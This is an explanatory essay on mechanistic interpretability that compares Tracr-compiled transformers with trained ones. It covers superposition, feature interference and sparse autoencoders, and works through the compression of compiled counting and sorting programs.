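# Superposition as the gap between compiled and trained transformers

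## Compiled transformers, trained transformers and superposition

A transformer is the type of neural network used in today's language models. Nearly every transformer in use is a trained transformer, meaning that gradient descent, a procedure of many small automatic corrections, has set all its weights from examples. Nobody knows beforehand what algorithm those weights will carry out. To make a compiled transformer, a programmer writes an algorithm as a short program, and a compiler calculates a set of weights that executes it. One can trace every number inside a compiled transformer to a variable in the program.

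Compiled transformers are tiny compared with language models and perform tasks such as counting letters, sorting short lists and checking brackets. They are used mainly in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computation a network performs and which of its parts perform it. Explanations of trained networks are hard to check because there is no known correct explanation to compare them with. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns a known program into a transformer, so researchers can check an explanation of the transformer against the program.

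A compiled transformer does not look much like a trained one. The best-known difference is in how they store information. Tracr gives each variable its own dimensions, whereas a trained network seems to represent many more properties of its input than its vectors have dimensions, using directions that overlap. This is called superposition, and most later work on it starts from *Toy Models of Superposition* by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022). They worried that superposition makes it very hard to list everything a network represents, which one would like to do to show that the network contains no circuit for, say, deliberate deception.

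### The parts of a transformer

A transformer turns each token of its input (a word, part of a word or a letter) into a vector. Every layer then reads from this vector and adds its result to it. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream, and it works as a memory that lets an early layer pass a value to a later one.

Attention layers move information between positions. An attention head computes a score for each pair of positions, and a softmax turns each position's scores into weights that sum to one. The head then adds to each position a weighted average of linearly transformed residual vectors. If x is the matrix of residual vectors, with one row per position, the attention pattern is A = softmax(x W_QK xᵀ) and the head's output is A x W_OV. The matrix W_QK determines which positions the head attends to, and W_OV determines what information it copies from them.

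Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately. They compute ReLU(x W₁) W₂, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

### From a program to weights

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, a small programming language designed around this division of labour. A variable in RASP is a sequence with one value per position, and the tokens and their indices are built in. Elementwise operations act on each position separately, as an MLP layer does. To move values between positions, a program first calls select, which compares two sequences and fills a table with true or false for each pair of positions. It then calls aggregate, which averages a sequence over the positions selected in each row of the table. If a row selects the first two of the values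 10, 20 and 30, aggregate returns 15 for that row. A select and an aggregate together make one attention head. RASP also has an operation, selector_width, that counts the selected positions. It has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

This program, from Lindner and colleagues, computes at each position what share of the tokens so far have been an x:

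```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input x, a, c, x it returns 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Weiss and colleagues could work out how many layers and heads a program needs, but they did not calculate the weights. Tracr does this in six steps. First, it traces the program into a graph with one node per operation. Second, it works out which values each node can produce, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are finite. Third, it translates each node independently into an MLP block or an attention block, using a library of hand-engineered blocks. The MLP blocks are lookup tables for discrete values and piecewise linear approximations for real numbers. Fourth, it assigns the blocks to layers, placing each block after those it depends on. If the architecture requires a layer that the program does not need, that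 layer does nothing.

In the fifth step, which matters most for superposition, Tracr builds the residual stream as the direct sum of the input and output spaces of all the blocks. Every variable gets its own orthogonal subspace throughout the network, even in layers before it has a value and after its last use, so a block can change only its own output variable. The sixth step turns this plan into weight matrices.

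For the counting program, the residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input embeddings, including a constant 1, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. The first MLP layer fills in is_x, and the second attention layer averages it over the positions so far and writes the result to frac_prevs. The first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing. Anyone with the labels can follow these steps on a plot of the activations. The drawback is that the stream has to be as wide as all the variables put together, even if the program needs each of them only briefly.

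A RASP selector either selects a position or doesn't, but the softmax in an attention head gives every position some weight. Tracr therefore multiplies the attention scores by 100 by default, so an unselected position gets about e⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of a selected one. When the program selects no position, the head attends to a marker at the beginning of the sequence, which Tracr requires for this reason.

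### Two encodings of a variable

Tracr can represent a variable within its subspace in two ways. The categorical encoding uses one dimension for each possible value and puts a 1 in the dimension of the current value. The numerical encoding uses a single dimension, whose magnitude is the value. With five positions numbered from 0, the index 2 is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) in the categorical encoding and 2 in the numerical one.

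The categorical format is the default, and it usually uses more dimensions than the numerical one. Tracr supports attention only between categorical variables. Because each value has its own dimension, W_QK can hold an entry for each pair of values that satisfies the comparison, whatever the comparison is. The numerical format is better suited to averages. The mean of 1, 0 and 0 is 1/3, which is a valid value for frac_prevs, but the mean of several categorical vectors is a blend that doesn't represent any value. A head in a Tracr model can therefore copy categorical values only if it never attends to more than one position at a time.

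The programmer makes this choice with an annotation. A trained network has no such annotation, so training could produce either format or something else.

### Features and interference

Trained transformers come without a program, so researchers speak of features: properties of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French". The usual working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction. If feature i has the value fᵢ and the direction wᵢ, the activation vector is roughly the sum

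h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ.

Elhage and colleagues admitted that they had no fully satisfactory definition of a feature. Features also do not correspond exactly to program variables. A categorical variable with five values counts as five features, while a numerical variable counts as one.

In a compiled transformer the directions are orthogonal. A space of d dimensions has room for at most d orthogonal directions, so a network that stores more than d features has to let some of them overlap. This overlap causes interference when a later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of h with wᵢ. For directions of length one, the result is fᵢ plus an interference term ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩fⱼ for every other active feature j. Overlap alone could equally be a sign of lost information, so *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by two conditions: the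 directions overlap, and a single decoder can still recover each feature to within a stated tolerance.

Networks can tolerate interference mostly because features are sparse. A language model may represent a person whose name appears less than once in a million tokens, and a feature that is nearly always absent almost never interferes with others. A nonlinear function can then remove the small interference that remains. Elhage and colleagues tested this on small networks that compress n features into d dimensions and try to reconstruct them by computing ReLU(WᵀWx + b). When the features were dense, the networks kept the d most important ones and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, the networks stored more than d of them, the less important ones first. Networks without the ReLU never stored more than d features, because in a linear model the harm from interference always outweighs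 the benefit of storing extra features.

The smallest case of superposition stores two features in one dimension. Let each feature independently equal 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and store them as h = f₁ − f₂. The readouts ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) are right unless both features are present, which happens with probability p². Then h is zero and both features seem absent. The total expected squared error is therefore 2p², compared with p for giving the whole dimension to one feature and always reporting the other as absent. Sharing the dimension gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. Shi and colleagues add that no linear readout of h can explain more than half of the variance of either feature, however rare the features are, so a weak linear probe is poor evidence that a feature is missing.

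### Five features in a plane

In their toy models, Elhage and colleagues found that five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, settle into a regular pentagon in two dimensions, with unit vectors w₁ to w₅. Neighbouring vectors are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.309. The other pairs are 144 degrees apart and have a cosine of −0.809. We can read a feature by taking the dot product with its vector, adding a bias of −0.31 and applying a ReLU.

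| Active features (value 1) | Dot products with w₁ to w₅ | After bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.309, 1.309, −0.5, −1.618, −0.5 | 1.00, 1.00, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.191, 0.618, 0.191, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |
| all five | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the readout identifies the right one. The bias is just large enough to remove the 0.309 that leaks into the two neighbours, and the ReLU sets the negative terms to zero. The active feature's value comes out as 0.69 instead of 1, and the trained toy networks correct this by making the vectors somewhat longer. The readout also works when two neighbours are active. But features 1 and 3, which are 144 degrees apart, nearly cancel. Both fall below the bias and are read as zero, while feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, is read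 as 0.31. With all five active, the vectors sum to zero, as they do when none are active, so no decoder can tell those two inputs apart.

If the features are independent and each is active 5% of the time, about a fifth of all inputs have exactly one active feature and about one in fifty has exactly two. Half of the possible pairs cause this readout error, so it occurs on about 1% of inputs. With five separate dimensions, two and a half times the width, all 32 combinations of present and absent features could be read correctly without any bias or ReLU. In the measure that Elhage and colleagues use, each feature of the pentagon has a dimensionality of 2/5.

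The pentagon could represent a categorical variable with five values without error, because exactly one of the values holds at any position. Interference occurs when features that can be present together have to share the plane. Some parts of a compiled residual stream are therefore much easier to compress than others.

Interference also affects the weights. If a later layer should respond only to feature 1, any weight along w₁ also makes it respond to features 2 and 5, each at 0.309 times the strength. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note they call very preliminary, that many of the connections found between features will be by-products of this kind, even if the features themselves are correct. This makes it harder to read a program from the weights, even after finding the features.

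### Storing features and computing on them

So far we have only stored features in the plane and read them back out. A network also has to compute new features from old ones, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes superposition in these two cases. Representational superposition compresses features in the residual stream and in the vectors inside attention heads. Computational superposition occurs among MLP neurons when there are fewer neurons than features to compute.

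Elhage and colleagues showed that a small network can also compute on features in superposition. The absolute value of x is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so computing it exactly takes two neurons per feature, and 40 neurons can handle 20 features. When they trained a network with 40 neurons on 100 sufficiently sparse features, it learned useful approximations of the absolute values for more than 40 of them.

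However, computing features takes far more neurons than storing them. The number of dimensions needed to store n yes-or-no features can grow as slowly as log n. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) sets limits on how many features a given number of neurons can process in parallel. Shi and colleagues state the limit as about d²/log d outputs for d neurons, for particular families of logical tasks and under assumptions about depth and parameters. Some constructions can compute with overlapping features. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes one, due to Hänni and colleagues, that alternates a layer of logical ANDs with a layer that corrects the accumulated errors.

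It is harder to tell when a trained network is computing in superposition. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) says that a layer does so if it has fewer neurons than output features. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) objects that several different mechanisms are compatible with a width far below the number of features, so the count alone can't identify which one a layer uses. Average error can also mislead, because a layer with enough outputs can have a tiny average error even if it gets one output wrong on every input.

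Researchers can compress a compiled transformer by learning a linear map from its residual stream to a narrower one. If they leave the layer weights unchanged, only the storage is in superposition, and the MLP neurons still work as the compiler built them.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features lie along overlapping directions, one can try to find those directions from the activations alone. This is dictionary learning, the search for a set of directions such that each activation is a sum of only a few of them. The common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer. In the basic form given by Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, an activation z of width d goes through an encoder and a decoder:

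c(z) = ReLU(z W_enc + b_enc)

ẑ = c(z) W_dec + b_dec

The code c(z) has many more entries than z has dimensions, and each row of W_dec is one candidate feature direction. Training minimizes

L(z) = ‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖c(z)‖₁.

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalizes the sum of the code's entries, weighted by α. Raising α makes the codes sparser but the reconstructions worse. Because the penalty grows with the size of each entry, an SAE of this form systematically underestimates how active a feature is. Some later versions avoid this by keeping the K largest entries and setting the others to zero.

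The method assumes that activations are sums of fixed directions and that few directions are active at a time. It also implicitly assumes that the network uses the sparsest adequate description. This last assumption can fail in the pentagon, where w₁ + w₃ is the same vector as 0.618 w₂. If features can take any value between 0 and 1, this vector could mean either that features 1 and 3 are both fully active or that feature 2 is active at 0.618. The penalty is 0.618α for feature 2 alone and 2α for the pair, so the method selects feature 2, which is usually correct on sparse data.

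Not all program variables fit these assumptions. A categorical variable does, although the SAE would at best recover its values separately, never the variable as a unit. But frac_prevs is far from sparse, because it is nonzero at every position from the first x onwards.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can score well on common evaluations without having found the correct directions. Shi and colleagues distinguish the claim that someone can read a feature's value from the claims that its direction is correct and that the network uses the feature. They cite a 2026 result by Korznikov and colleagues, in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. The true directions in a compiled transformer are known, so researchers can compare an SAE's directions with them directly.

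### The other differences

Compiled and trained transformers also differ in ways other than superposition. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge most of these differences when they discuss Tracr's limits.

| | Compiled with Tracr | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | Orthogonal, reserved in every layer | Probably overlapping and reused |
| Position of features | On the coordinate axes | Often unrelated to the axes |
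| Weights | Hand-built blocks, mostly zeros | Learned, rarely exactly zero |
| Attention | Equal weight on selected positions, almost none elsewhere | Graded |
| Layer norm (rescaling of the residual vector) | None | Usual |
| Output | The result of a fixed algorithm | In language models, probabilities for the next token |
| Algorithm | The one in the program | Whatever training arrives at |

Some of these have nothing to do with superposition. Suppose we rotate a compiled transformer's residual stream by an arbitrary angle, and rotate the weights that read from it and write to it to match. The model computes exactly what it did before, but its variables no longer lie on the axes, and most of the zeros in those weights are gone. Each dimension now responds to many variables, so to someone who looks at single dimensions the model seems as tangled as a trained network. But the variables are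 still orthogonal, and a single rotation restores the original model. The compiled model has lost two of its most conspicuous oddities without acquiring any superposition, so a tangled appearance is weak evidence of superposition.

A more serious difference is that a trained transformer may not learn the program's algorithm. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on tasks for which they had RASP programs, giving each network the number of layers and heads that the program called for. Most reached at least 99.5% accuracy. On one counting task, the learned attention pattern closely resembled the program's. On reversing a sequence, the second layer matched the program, but the head in the first layer attended more to the last position, whereas the program spreads its attention evenly. The sorting program needs two layers, but networks with one layer sorted just as well, apparently by counting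 how often each letter of a small alphabet occurs and writing out the result in order.

In a further experiment, Weiss and colleagues also trained the networks to reproduce the program's attention patterns. On three of the harder tasks, including sorting, the networks then learned similar patterns and kept their accuracy above 99%. Gradient descent can evidently find the program's solution when given suitable guidance, but without it may find a different one. No account of how features share dimensions would have predicted which solution it finds.

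It is unclear whether superposition is the main difference between compiled and trained transformers. If it is, compressing a compiled transformer until its variables share dimensions should make it resemble a trained one, and dictionary learning should be able to recover the variables. If the algorithm, the encodings, the attention and the hand-built layers matter as much, the compressed model is still a compiled model with fewer dimensions, and a method that recovers its variables may still fail on a language model. Lindner and colleagues lean towards caution and treat success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for an interpretability method.

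## Counting tokens: a compiled program compressed from 14 dimensions to 6

The counting program introduced above, called frac_prevs after its last variable, is small enough that one can list everything in its residual stream. Lindner and colleagues used it as their first example of compression. Their compiled model has these 14 dimensions:

| Dimensions | Number | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| tokens: a, b, c, x, bos, pad | 6 | 1 for the current token, otherwise 0 |
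| indices: 0 to 4 | 5 | 1 for the current position, otherwise 0 |
| one | 1 | Always 1 |
| is_x | 1 | Empty until the first MLP layer |
| frac_prevs | 1 | Empty until the second attention layer |

Here bos is the marker at the beginning of the sequence, and pad is a filler for short sequences.

### The forward pass

For the input `bos, x, a, c, x`, the vector at the first x starts with a 1 in each of `tokens:x`, one index dimension and the constant dimension. The other eleven entries are zero. Tracr's architecture always starts with an attention layer, but here that layer adds nothing because the program has no values to move yet.

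The program's first line, `is_x = (tokens == "x")`, became the first MLP layer, a lookup table that writes a 1 to is_x wherever tokens:x is 1. The second attention layer carries out the other two lines. Its W_QK comes from `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` and compares the indices of two positions. Its W_OV comes from `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` and copies is_x into the frac_prevs dimension, so the head writes the average of is_x over the selected positions.

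| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention weights on x, a, c, x | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The bos marker gets almost no weight. If the head counted it as an ordinary token, the first result would be 1/2 instead of 1. The model returns the bottom row of the table.

Language models usually have a causal mask, which prevents each position from attending to later ones. This compiled model has none, so the program compares indices to exclude later tokens. Tracr can also compile programs for causal attention, and Lindner and colleagues note that frac_prevs then doesn't have to build the mask. That version would not need the five index dimensions, so how far one can compress the model depends partly on a compiler setting.

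### One matrix for reading and writing

To compress the model, Lindner and colleagues put the same matrix W between the residual stream and every layer. W has D = 14 rows, one for each compiled dimension, and d columns, one for each dimension of the narrower stream. Row i is the vector wᵢ, the direction that variable i receives in the new stream. With row vectors, as in the formulas for attention above, the two operations are

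writing: h = xW

reading: x̂ = hWᵀ.

The paper's notation is inconsistent about which of the two matrices is transposed. The matrix of overlaps between the variables, which is WWᵀ in this convention, appears in the paper as WᵀW.

The compressed model then runs in four steps:

1. It multiplies the 14-dimensional input vector by W, which gives a vector h of width d.
2. Each layer multiplies h by Wᵀ to get 14 numbers back, and applies its original weights to them.
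3. The layer multiplies its 14-dimensional result by W and adds it to h.
4. After the last layer, the model takes its answer from the frac_prevs entry of hWᵀ.

Reading variable i gives ‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ plus interference from the other active variables. Unlike the readout in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, this one has no bias or ReLU to remove small errors, so only the nonlinear functions inside the frozen layers can remove them.

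Training changes W and leaves all other weights as the compiler set them. It minimizes the sum of two losses. The output loss is the squared error between the answers of the compiled and the compressed model, or a cross-entropy for programs whose output is categorical. The layer loss is

L_layer = Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − ŷᵢ‖²,

where yᵢ and ŷᵢ are the output vectors of layer i in the compiled and the compressed model. A compressed model could in principle reach the right answers by some other route, and the layer loss is there to discourage this. Lindner and colleagues gave both losses equal weight and report that other weightings led to similar results.

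Training used AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent that shrinks the weights a little at every step. It ran for 300,000 steps with 256 sequences per step, and the learning rate fell linearly from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ over the first half. Each run took one to four hours on two processor cores. This is a lot of training for a small problem, since W contains only 84 numbers when d = 6 and there are only 256 four-letter sequences of a, b, c and x.

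The procedure leaves much of the compiled model unchanged. Multiplying W into the attention weights would turn W_QK into the d × d matrix WᵀW_QKW, which probably has few zeros. But the first attention layer and the last MLP layer would still add nothing to the stream, and the working MLP layer would have as many neurons as before. Lindner and colleagues mention less restrictive versions, such as using a different matrix at each layer, using separate matrices for embedding and unembedding, or training other weights along with W. These might produce more realistic models but would also make it less certain that the model still follows the program.

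### What remains in fewer dimensions

With six dimensions, the compressed model performed essentially as well as the original with 14. Below six, the loss began to rise. These results are averages over ten random seeds. Lindner and colleagues also compared the directions of the layer outputs in the two models and found a cosine similarity close to 1, so the compressed counting model seems to take the same steps as the compiled one, up to differences in scale. (Their sorting program did not pass this check.)

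The overlap matrix WWᵀ shows how the variables share space in a model with d = 8, two more dimensions than it needs. The matrix has one row and one column per variable, and each diagonal entry is the squared length of that variable's vector. The variables tokens:x, is_x and frac_prevs mostly had dimensions to themselves, though is_x and tokens:x shared part of their space. The indices had overlapping directions, and the compression discarded tokens:a, tokens:b and tokens:c.

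Much of this follows from how the model reads its answer, which it takes directly from the frac_prevs direction with no nonlinear step afterwards. If that direction overlapped with tokens:x by 0.1, the answer would be too high by 0.1 at every x, unless another overlap cancelled the error. Keeping frac_prevs separate is the simplest way to avoid this. By contrast, no layer needs tokens:a as input or writes to it, so storing it would reduce neither loss. Any vector for tokens:a could only interfere with the others, so its best length is zero.

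Lindner and colleagues say the indices overlap because they are sparse and never occur together. No two indices are active at the same position, but an attention score depends on the indices of two positions, and the overlaps affect both. The head must also give equal weight to all the positions it selects. With Tracr's default factor of 100, a difference of only 0.01 between two unscaled scores makes one weight e ≈ 2.7 times the other. Some arrangements of the five vectors would therefore ruin the average, but training evidently produced one that doesn't.

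For comparison, Lindner and colleagues compressed the stream to eight dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the activations vary most. Unlike the trained W, PCA did not single out the variables that the program needs. This is unsurprising. If the four letters are equally likely, tokens:a and tokens:x both have a variance of 3/16, so variance gives no basis for keeping one and dropping the other. The program's output, frac_prevs, has only about half that variance over the four positions, because averages vary less than the values that go into them, so it ranks below a letter that the program ignores.

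### How much overlap six dimensions require

One can calculate how much interference there would be if the model kept all 14 variables. For n vectors of length one in d dimensions, let μ be the largest overlap between any two of them, ignoring signs. The Welch bound, which *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) uses to estimate how wide a transformer must be to count tokens, says that

μ ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1))).

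For 14 vectors in six dimensions, this is √(8/78), or 0.32. If a model stored all its variables as vectors of equal length, then in at least one pair, a fully active variable would change the model's reading of the other by 0.32, about twice the difference between the answers 1/3 and 1/2.

This proof of the bound uses the same inequality as the one in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026). The n × n overlap matrix has ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to n. At most d of them are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least n²/d. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix, which is n from the diagonal plus at most μ² from each of the n(n − 1) other entries. So n²/d ≤ n + n(n − 1)μ², and solving for μ gives the bound.

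The same inequality sets a minimum for the sum of all squared overlaps, n²/d − n, which is a better guide to the total interference than the worst pair. In six dimensions, the two minimums are:

| Directions stored | n | Largest overlap | Sum of squared overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All variables | 14 | 0.32 | 18.7 |
| Without tokens a, b and c | 11 | 0.29 | 9.2 |
| Also without pad, and with is_x and tokens:x on one direction | 9 | 0.25 | 4.5 |
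| Any six variables | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Dropping three useless letters hardly changes the interference between the worst pair, but it halves the minimum total interference. For total interference, which letters the compression drops matters as much as how it arranges the rest.

The bound is only a rough guide. It assumes vectors of length one, which the learned vectors need not have, and it may be unreachable for a given n and d. For the pentagon it gives 0.61, while the largest overlap is 0.81. It also treats all pairs alike, although the model can tolerate far more overlap between some pairs than others. Suppose, in the case with nine directions, that frac_prevs and the shared direction for x each take a dimension of their own. The remaining seven variables must then fit into four dimensions, which raises the bound for them to 0.35. The variables that the model reads directly can thus be kept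 separate, but this increases the overlap among the others.

### Three ways to save dimensions

A large part of the reduction from 14 dimensions to 6 has causes other than superposition. When the compression drops tokens a, b and c, it saves dimensions by losing information. If all three have vectors of length zero, no decoder can tell an a from a b. This fails the second condition in Shi and colleagues' definition, that a decoder must be able to recover each feature.

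The directions for is_x and tokens:x overlap for a different reason. After the first MLP layer, the two variables always have the same value, so the overlap changes the size of a readout but still lets it distinguish x from other tokens. Suppose both vectors have length one and overlap by 0.5. Ignoring the other variables, reading is_x then gives 1.5 at every x and 0 at every other token, and slightly shorter vectors bring the 1.5 down to 1. This does not depend on sparsity, since it would work just as well if half of all tokens were an x. It might still satisfy the definition of superposition, because the directions overlap and one can recover both values.

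Lindner and colleagues regarded this effect of shared information as new. In preliminary experiments, the pattern of overlaps changed when they varied how much information two variables shared. They wrote that earlier models of superposition do not explain this, and they left the question to future work. Trained transformers probably also represent many properties that largely determine one another, so shared information may be part of the reason directions overlap in a language model.

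The indices come closest to superposition in the usual sense. Each is active at only one position, and the model stores them in overlapping directions. But they are an easy case because they are the values of a single categorical variable. Exactly one index is active at an ordinary position, so the five add up to the constant stored in the dimension called "one". The counting program has no group of rare, independent features that could occasionally be active at the same position.

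A rough count suggests that most of the eight dimensions saved were ones the compiler hadn't needed, so most of the compression doesn't require overlap between variables that carry different information. The program doesn't need the four dimensions for tokens a, b, c and pad, which leaves ten. Two more are redundant after the first MLP layer, because is_x repeats tokens:x and the constant is the sum of the indices. That leaves eight, so in a model of width six some of them must overlap or be dropped.

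PCA does not help much in separating these causes because it ignores the task. A better comparison would be with the best model of the same width whose variables all have orthogonal directions. Shi and colleagues define the benefit of superposition as the improvement in reconstruction over the best orthogonal representation. For frac_prevs, one could train W under the constraint that every pair of variables has either orthogonal or identical directions. If that model also worked with six dimensions, the overlaps among the indices would be convenient but not necessary.

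Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, looked for superposition in compressed Tracr models more directly. They compiled programs for reversing and sorting a sequence and compressed them in much the same way, but added a ReLU to the readout so that small interference terms could cancel out, as in the toy models. They then trained an SAE on the activations and calculated each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation. From these shares they computed a number of effective features,

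F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ),

which is 5 if five features have equal shares and close to 1 if a single feature dominates. In their terms, a layer with N dimensions is in superposition when F is greater than N. On toy models with a known structure, the estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with the value calculated from the weights.

Neither program showed superposition in this sense. The reversal model started with 45 dimensions but had only about 12 effective features, and the sorting model had about 10. As the width shrank, F/N rose from about 0.3 to 1 and stopped there. Further compression reduced the number of effective features along with the width, and eventually the model stopped working. Bereska and colleagues think the likely reason is a lack of sparsity, since a program that rearranges a sequence uses most of its variables on every input, so interference would do constant damage.

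They call these findings preliminary, and the findings should be applied to the counting program with caution. They did not test frac_prevs, and the absolute value of F depends on the size of the SAE. The measure also gives little weight to rarely active features, which a network can most easily store in superposition. In the small language model Pythia-70M, for instance, 21,000 SAE features in one layer amounted to 5,600 effective ones. That was still far more than the layer's width, so the measure can detect large-scale superposition.

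Bereska and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on reversal and sorting, using the same architectures as the compiled models. The trained models had the same numbers of effective features as the compiled ones, 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting. So on both tasks, the compiled model was wider than it needed to be, and the trained model showed no superposition either.

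## Sorting: a compressed model that changes its program variable

Unlike the compressed counting model, a compressed sorting model failed the comparison of layer outputs, although it sorted almost perfectly. Lindner and colleagues traced the failure to a single variable, target_pos, which the compressed model apparently stores in a different format from the compiled model.

### How the program sorts

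The program, sort_unique, sorts a list of numbers without duplicates. It has four lines:

1. A select marks, for each token, all the tokens in the list that are smaller.
2. selector_width counts the marked tokens, and the count becomes the variable target_pos.
3. A second select matches each position with the token whose target_pos equals the position's index.
4. An aggregate copies the matching token to that position.

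Because positions start at 0, the number of smaller tokens is also the token's position in the sorted list. (The paper's listing has <= instead of < in the first line, but then each token would count itself and end up one position too far along. The version in the program library from DeepMind has <.)

An attention head can average but not add, so Tracr needs two layers for selector_width. The head attends equally to the bos marker and to all the smaller tokens, and it copies a 1 from the marker and a 0 from everything else. If w tokens are smaller, the result is x = 1/(1 + w), and the MLP layer recovers w as 1/x − 1. For the list 3, 1, 2, this gives:

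| | 3 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller tokens | 1 and 2 | none | 1 |
| Result of the attention head | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| target_pos | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Categorical encoding | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |

In the second attention layer, each position fetches the token that belongs there. Each position's query is its own index, and each token's key is its target_pos. Position 0 attends to the token with target_pos 0, which is the 1. Position 1 fetches the 2 and position 2 fetches the 3, so the output is 1, 2, 3. The last MLP layer does nothing.

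Duplicates break this scheme. In the list 2, 1, 2, both 2s have target position 1. No token has target position 2, so that position attends to the marker. Weiss and colleagues break ties with a combination of selectors that Tracr doesn't support. Lindner and colleagues instead add a small multiple of the index to each number before comparing. With steps of 1/5, the list 2, 4, 1, 2 becomes 2, 4.2, 1.4, 2.6, which has no ties.

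### What happened to target_pos

Lindner and colleagues compressed sort_unique the same way as the counting program, training only the matrix W. The compressed model's accuracy came close to 100%, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original model's stayed around 0.8. This corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, at which 36% of a vector's squared length lies outside the original direction.

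An average of 0.8 could come from three layers at 0.8 or from two perfect layers and one at 0.4, so Lindner and colleagues inspected the outputs layer by layer. They found that the discrepancy came from target_pos. The compiled model uses one dimension for each possible position, whereas the compressed model uses a single dimension for all of them. (The paper calls both models "compiled" here, evidently by mistake.) They took the single dimension as a sign that the compressed model had switched to a numerical encoding.

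The encoding can change while the layers that write and read it stay frozen, because W determines which vector each value of target_pos gets in the narrower stream. Suppose W gives position k the vector k·u, where u has length one. All the positions then lie on one line, and the stream holds the number k. When a later layer reads position 2 back through Wᵀ, it receives (0, 2, 4) instead of (0, 0, 1). The change could have come about this way, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did.

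The layer loss penalizes this kind of departure, and the encoding changed anyway. Presumably the saved dimensions were worth the penalty.

None of the savings in the counting model worked like this. The compressed sorting model hasn't dropped target_pos or merged it with a duplicate. Whether this is superposition depends on how one counts features. If each target position is a feature, several features share one dimension and a nonlinear decoder can still separate them. If target_pos is one feature, it has a dimension to itself and nothing interferes with it. Such a change could also help explain why Bereska and colleagues' compressed sorting models lost effective features as they got narrower. However, the encoding can't be identified from a count of effective features.

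### How attention could select a position from a number

With the categorical encoding, the score for query q and key k is 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. With numbers, attention needs a different score. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a guide to building transformer components by hand, describes one that works:

2qk − k² = q² − (q − k)².

For a given query, q² is the same for every key, so the score is highest where k equals q and falls away on both sides like a parabola. For three positions the scores are:

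| | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| q = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| q = 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The right key's score is always at least 1 higher than any other key's. After Tracr multiplies the scores by 100, every other key would get at most e⁻¹⁰⁰ times the right key's weight. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) uses a score of the same form to look up entries in a table, and bounds the error from the small weights that softmax gives the wrong entries.

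This only illustrates what attention can do. Lindner and colleagues did not report how the second attention layer of their compressed model reads target_pos. An attention score is linear in the key's vector, so the key has to supply both k and k² to produce the score above. If it supplies k alone, the score for a given query is a straight line, a + bk. That line is either flat or highest at one end, so attention from a position in the middle of the list could not single out the token that belongs there.

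The query doesn't have this problem, since any term in q² is the same for all keys. But in sort_unique, target_pos is the key. If the compressed model keeps target_pos in one dimension, the head needs some other information to select the middle positions. It might get this from the token, which is stored at the same position and tends to be larger when its target position is higher. Or target_pos might have a small component outside its main dimension that is easy to miss in a plot of averages.

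Two dimensions are enough for a linear score to pick out any one value, for example when each value k is placed at the point (k, k²). Points spaced evenly around a circle also work, like the five vectors of the pentagon. So there are encodings between one dimension per value and one dimension in total, although Tracr offers only those two extremes.

### A setback and an opportunity

Lindner and colleagues call the result a setback for adding compression to the compiler, because the compiler's annotations are no longer the exact ground truth. Suppose an interpretability method, tested on the compressed model, finds a single direction for the target position. The method would probably be right, but it would be scored as wrong against the annotations. A method that reported a separate direction for each position would get a perfect score, even though it would be describing the model before compression.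 Checking the model's accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the compressed model sorts correctly.

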